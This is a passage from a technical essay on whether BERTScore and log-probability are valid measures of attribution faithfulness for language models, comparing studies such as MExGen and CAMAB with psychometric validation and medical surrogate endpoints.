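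| Scalarizer | With BERTScore, XSUM | With BERTScore, SQuAD | With log-probability, XSUM | With log-probability, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Cosine between whole-text embeddings | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SUMM | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| BARTScore | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

BARTScore and SUMM both give the new answer to a second language model and measure how probable that model finds the original answer.

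If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two attributions with a rank correlation of 0.91 put a random pair of segments in the same order about 87% of the time. This falls to about 70% for a correlation of 0.58 and 66% for 0.47, compared with 50% for guessing. BERTScore and embedding cosine therefore produce nearly interchangeable attributions, while BERTScore and log-probability often rank two segments in opposite orders.

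The text-only measures correlate highly partly because they share models and inputs. BARTScore and SUMM correlate at 0.95 on XSUM, but both run on the summarization model that wrote the summaries. BERTScore and the entailment measure also share a model, although they use it differently. More importantly, all five text-only measures compare the same pairs of answers, so they all miss any fall in probability that leaves the wording unchanged, and they will agree in those cases.

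### Is BERTScore the best stand-in for log-probability?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that BERTScore best approximates log-probability when a provider returns only text, with embedding cosine close behind. Their results make BERTScore a reasonable choice, but they don't show that it is better than embedding cosine, which takes much less compute. When scores are compared by rank, the two tie at 0.58 on XSUM, clearly ahead of SUMM and BARTScore. On SQuAD, all five text-only measures fall between 0.44 and 0.47, or between 0.37 and 0.39 with C-LIME in place of L-SHAP. When scores are compared by cosine similarity instead, embedding cosine slightly beats BERTScore on XSUM with C-LIME (0.72 against 0.71), and entailment slightly beats it on SQuAD (0.86 against 0.85).

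A measure can also be the best available stand-in and still be a poor one. When two measures disagree, we can't tell from a correlation of 0.58 which one is wrong, since harmless rewording can lower log-probability too.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared the attributions using perturbation curves. They deleted text in order of score per token, highest first, until a fifth of the tokens were gone, and plotted how far a chosen measure fell. A better attribution makes the curve rise faster. They drew the curves with log-probability, BERTScore and SUMM, and an attribution generally did best on the measure that had produced it. Attributions made with log-probability also did well on the other two measures, which is why the researchers recommend log-probability wherever it is available.

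This matching can change how large an advantage looks. Another experiment compared MExGen's ranking of the parts of a news article that had mattered most to its summary with the ranking the model Granite-3.3 gave when asked. On CNN/DailyMail, with log-probability as the measure, the area under the curve was 17.3 for MExGen with C-LIME and 7.1 for the model's own ranking. With BARTScore, it was 11.9 and 8.9. Both measures favour MExGen, but their agreement is less of a confirmation than it appears, because MExGen had an advantage in each comparison from computing its attributions with the same measure used to evaluate them.

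### What 88 practitioners thought

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then recruited 96 employees of a large technology company who described themselves as machine learning practitioners, and kept the responses of 88. The participants saw news articles from a pool of ten, each with a summary by DistilBART and highlights showing which parts had high attribution scores. They chose which of two sets of highlights better explained how the model had generated the summary, and which they preferred.

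| Question | BERTScore highlights | Log-probability highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Better explains how the model wrote the summary | 57% | 35% |
| Preferred | 64% | 31% |

The rest said that the highlights were identical. The 95% interval for the 57% runs from 50% to 65%. It appears to be calculated as if the 176 answers were independent, although each person gave two answers about the same article. BERTScore's lead would probably survive a stricter analysis, since it was preferred in 101 of the 162 answers that expressed a choice. But the study used only ten articles, so the result could depend on which ones the researchers picked.

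Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the study broadly agrees with their automatic tests, but some of its results conflict with them. The automatic tests led them to recommend log-probability, whereas the participants favoured BERTScore. When comparing three ways of computing the scores, the participants judged C-LIME significantly more faithful than L-SHAP (p = 0.011), but showed no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, an existing method (p = 0.57). Yet on the same model and dataset, the area under the perturbation curve for C-LIME was 13.6, almost the same as L-SHAP's 13.8 and well above PartitionSHAP's 9.4.

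Both sets of results could be right, because they concern different properties. As Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge, the study measures how well people think a method explains the model, which is not necessarily how well it does. Participants who see an article, a summary and some highlights cannot see what DistilBART used, and they may find highlights more convincing when the highlighted words resemble the summary. The study gives a reason to show people BERTScore-based highlights, but it is weak evidence that those highlights are faithful.

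### Where CAMAB's two metrics disagree

Three of the four disagreements in Pan and colleagues' results concern HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B. At every value of *k*, SHAP beats ContextCite by 0.077 to 0.087 on log-probability but trails it by only 0.001 to 0.014 on BERTScore. If BERTScore varies across questions as much as the earlier estimate assumed, a gap of 0.014 is about one standard error. These results are therefore best read as showing a clear difference on log-probability and none on BERTScore.

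Pan and colleagues' results for larger budgets are more revealing. These are for HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B and the top five sentences removed.

| Method and metric | 20 calls | 40 calls | 60 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, log-probability drop (higher is better) | 0.414 | 0.648 | 0.710 | 0.747 |
| CAMAB, log-probability drop | 0.647 | 0.717 | 0.733 | 0.730 |
| SHAP, BERTScore (lower is better) | 0.562 | 0.453 | 0.423 | 0.422 |
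| CAMAB, BERTScore | 0.445 | 0.407 | 0.402 | 0.404 |

With 100 calls, SHAP does better on log-probability, but CAMAB does better on BERTScore. The same is true when only three sentences are removed.

SHAP's results suggest how this can happen. Increasing the number of calls from 20 to 40 improved SHAP a great deal on both metrics. Increasing it from 60 to 100 improved the log-probability drop by another 0.037 but BERTScore by only 0.001. SHAP computes its scores from the log-probability of the original answer, so the later calls may have reflected changes in probability that hardly affect what the model writes. The difference could also be noise. Either way, the metrics agree about large improvements but not about small ones, and competing methods usually differ by small amounts.

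### How a shared bias creates agreement

Two metrics can agree almost perfectly while neither says much about the property of interest. Let *Q* be the true quality of an attribution method. Let *B* be its tendency to choose text whose deletion disrupts the answer for some other reason, such as the opening sentence that names Harrison. Deleting such text lowers both BERTScore and log-probability. Let *e* be random noise, and suppose that two metrics measure

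$$M_1 = Q + 2B, \qquad M_2 = Q + 2B + e,$$

where *Q*, *B* and *e* are independent and each has a variance of 1. The variance of *M*₁ is 1 + 4 = 5, the variance of *M*₂ is 6, and their covariance is 5. The correlations are then

$$\mathrm{corr}(M_1,M_2)=\frac{5}{\sqrt{5\times 6}}\approx 0.91,\qquad \mathrm{corr}(M_1,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\approx 0.45,\qquad \mathrm{corr}(M_2,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt6}\approx 0.41.$$

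The metrics agree with each other about twice as well as either agrees with the truth. Suppose a developer's change to a method lowers *Q* by 1 and raises *B* by 1. Both metrics go up by 1 (−1 + 2), and the developer reports an improvement, citing the agreement between the metrics as confirmation. Any change that raises *B* by more than half as much as it lowers *Q* will also raise both metrics.

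The 0.91 was chosen to match MExGen's figure for BERTScore and embedding cosine, but those measures aren't necessarily this biased. Two equally good metrics whose only errors were random and independent would also correlate at 0.91 if each correlated with *Q* at √0.91 ≈ 0.95. Two metrics that measured only *B* could correlate with each other at 0.91 too, but their correlation with *Q* would be zero. Agreement is the same in all three cases, so a researcher can't use it to tell which one applies, however high it is.

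### What psychologists require

Psychologists have faced this problem for much longer, because they can't directly observe a trait such as honesty either. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring the same trait, while validity requires agreement between ways that are as different as possible. The 0.91 agreement between BERTScore and embedding cosine is much closer to the reliability end.

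Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because a score reflects both what is measured and how. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits with at least two methods and compare all the correlations. One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren that used classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected mainly a general opinion of the child, but a researcher who had only the ratings could have concluded that courtesy and honesty were closely related.

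Campbell and Fiske (1959) ask for two kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Convergent evidence is a substantial correlation between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lower correlation with measures of other traits, including measures that use the same method. A test can therefore fail because it correlates too highly with a measure it was supposed to differ from.

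For BERTScore as a test of attributions, this means making comparisons across many attribution methods. The score to validate is the drop in BERTScore after a removal.

| Compare the fall in BERTScore with | What the two have in common | Result that would support BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| How often the method finds a planted source | The property, but not the procedure | A high correlation |
| The fall in embedding cosine | The property and most of the procedure | A high correlation, though it adds little |
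| BERTScore between the chosen passages and the answer | Text similarity, but not the property | A clearly lower correlation than with planted sources |
| People's judgments of whether the passages support the answer | Neither | A clearly lower correlation than with planted sources |

A simpler discriminant test needs no attribution method. A researcher could collect pairs of answers, have people mark which pairs differ in meaning and which differ only in wording, and check whether BERTScore falls more when the meaning changes. BERTScore could fail this test, as in the example where "He was 24" scored higher against "He was 25" than a faithful paraphrase did.

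Pan and colleagues report removal scores and, in a smaller check, agreement with marked supporting sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report many correlations between measures of the same property. Neither paper makes the most informative comparison in the table, between BERTScore and a source known in advance.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a stricter standard for a related problem. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that is supposed to stand in for the outcome that matters. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a treatment's effect on the surrogate should be a valid test of its effect on the true outcome. His main condition can be written as

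$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S),$$

where *T* is the true outcome, *S* is the surrogate and *Z* is the treatment. Once a doctor knows the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the forecast.

A correlation between a surrogate and an outcome is not enough to validate the surrogate. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets made this point in a 1996 review of trials in which surrogates had misled doctors. The best-known case involved drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors expected suppressing them to help. In a large trial, patients taking either of two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

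For attributions, *Z* is the attribution method, *S* is the BERTScore after removal, and *T* is whether the attribution is right. The condition requires that two attributions with the same BERTScore be equally likely to be right, whichever method produced them. With planted sources, a researcher could check this directly by grouping attributions from several methods by BERTScore and seeing whether, within a group, some methods find the planted source more often than others. In the example with *Q* and *B*, the condition fails whenever methods differ in bias at a given level of quality. Hsia and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of failure with a wrapper built to raise removal scores.

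### Two comparisons of the same texts

*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between checking a calculation and validating a measure. The researchers asked two language models to classify texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, copy out the words that served as evidence, and explain the decision either in the language of the text or in English. They then measured how much the copied words overlapped with those that people had marked as evidence. Because exact word matching can miss different forms of the same word, they repeated the comparison with BERTScore.

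The two measures moved in the same direction in 42 of 48 cases, with a correlation of 0.88 between them. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the patterns are not an artifact of the matching rule. However, their detailed tables contain only 24 changes from one explanation language to the other (three tasks, four languages and two models), and the measures agree on all 24. It is unclear how they arrived at 48 cases and six disagreements.

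Even perfect agreement would be little evidence of faithfulness here, because both measures compare the same copied words with the same human evidence. Where the two passages share words, exact matching counts the overlap and BERTScore pairs near-identical tokens. Banerjee and colleagues designed the check to address the worry about word forms, and it does, but it cannot show whether the model used the words it copied.

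They tested that separately by masking the copied evidence and counting how often the model's classification changed. The results for Hindi texts and Qwen2.5-7B show how far the measures can diverge.

| Task | Measure | Explained in Hindi | Explained in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Word overlap with human evidence | 0.417 | 0.467 |
| | BERTScore with human evidence | 0.623 | 0.659 |
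| | Classifications changed by masking | 0.719 | 0.461 |
| Fact checking | Word overlap with human evidence | 0.197 | 0.243 |
| | BERTScore with human evidence | 0.448 | 0.478 |
| | Classifications changed by masking | 0.579 | 0.101 |

Switching to English explanations improved both overlap measures in 16 of the 24 comparisons but made the removal result worse in all 24. A researcher with only the overlap measures would have seen them usually agree in favor of English explanations.

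The removal result is open to question, because a model that copies fewer words when it explains itself in English gives the researcher less to mask. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Hindi example in which the model dropped one of two phrases. But copying fewer words should normally make the keep-only result worse too, and that result improved in all 24 comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues interpret the two results together to mean that the copied words read like a neat justification but the model didn't need them.

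The study does validate word overlap well, but as a measure of plausibility. Bilingual raters scored how convincing the written explanations were, without seeing the copied evidence. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the overlap scores. Human rating and word counting are very different procedures, so this agreement is harder to explain away than the 0.88.

### Automatic scores and usefulness to people

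A measure can track how convincing an explanation is without predicting whether the explanation helps anyone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with image classifiers in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 members of the public an image, the classifier's label and its confidence, usually with a visual explanation, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw a heatmap of the pixels that had influenced the classifier, while others saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

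The common automatic scores for heatmaps measure how well the highlighted area overlaps a box people drew around the object. For GradCAM, a popular heatmap method, these scores correlated at 0.15 to 0.22 with people's accuracy on ImageNet photographs. A correlation of 0.22 would account for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for another heatmap method on ImageNet, and for both methods on photographs of dog breeds.

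Nguyen and colleagues also included a heatmap that marked the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. On ImageNet, people who saw it were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for GradCAM and 76.1% for the similar training images. A heatmap made without the classifier helped people about as much as one derived from it, so usefulness is no better than plausibility as a test of faithfulness.

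These results come from images and overlap scores, so they are not direct evidence about BERTScore or removal tests. The correlations also cover only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, where a person had to accept the label to be right. Heatmap overlap might matter more when the classifier is wrong. But the experiment measured what people do with the explanation, which is the kind of evidence that a claim of usefulness needs.

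### How much agreement should raise confidence

Defenders of using several metrics can reply that no single test is perfect, and that most sciences make progress through agreement between tests with different weaknesses. They are right, and we can use the model with *Q* and *B* to work out how much evidence the agreement provides.

Suppose a researcher compares two attribution methods drawn at random, and all the quantities are normally distributed. A metric whose correlation with *Q* is ρ picks the better method with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 65% for a correlation of 0.45. When two metrics pick the same method, the probability that it is the better one is

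$$\frac{\tfrac14+\tfrac{1}{2\pi}\left(\arcsin\rho_{1Q}+\arcsin\rho_{2Q}+\arcsin\rho_{12}\right)}{\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\rho_{12}},$$

where ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the metrics and the other two are their correlations with *Q*. The table applies this to metrics that are about equally good individually but share different amounts of their bias.

| Bias in the two metrics | Correlation between them | How often they pick the same method | Chance that it is the better one |
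|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared, with a little extra noise in one | 0.91 | 87% | 66% |
| Half shared | 0.60 | 70% | 71% |
| Entirely separate | 0.20 | 56% | 76% |

Agreement from a second metric raises the researcher's confidence from 65% to only 66% when the two metrics share a bias, but to 76% when their biases are separate, although metrics with separate biases agree much less often. Adding more metrics widens the gap. The average of ten metrics with separate biases would have a correlation of about 0.85 with *Q*, while the average of any number that share *B* would never get above 0.45.

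BERTScore and log-probability are only partly independent. Rewording can mislead both, but only BERTScore is likely to miss a changed number. If both show that deleting the sentences CAMAB chose affects the answer far more than deleting random ones, a quirk of one formula is unlikely to explain the result. Their agreement doesn't rule out errors caused by the deletion itself, such as an unfamiliar prompt or a missing introduction, because both metrics depend on the same deletions. CAMAB's better match with the marked sentences in HotpotQA is more independent evidence, but it concerns whether sentences support the answer, not whether the model relied on them.

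Research on attention weights offers a more trustworthy example of agreement. DeYoung and colleagues found that deleting the words with the most attention lowered a classifier's confidence barely more than deleting random words did. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reached a similar result without deleting anything. It gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so that only these words carried information about the label. A model learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy, so it must have used them. Yet they received only 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the words.

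A removal test and a test with a known source can fail for different reasons. Unfamiliar input could distort the removal result but not the attention scores on the altered reviews, because the model had learned to classify reviews in that form. The altered reviews are artificial, while the removal test used ordinary text. Attention also agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked in DeYoung and colleagues' data, which is discriminant evidence that the removal test was not just measuring plausibility again. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks, but BERTScore still needs one like it.
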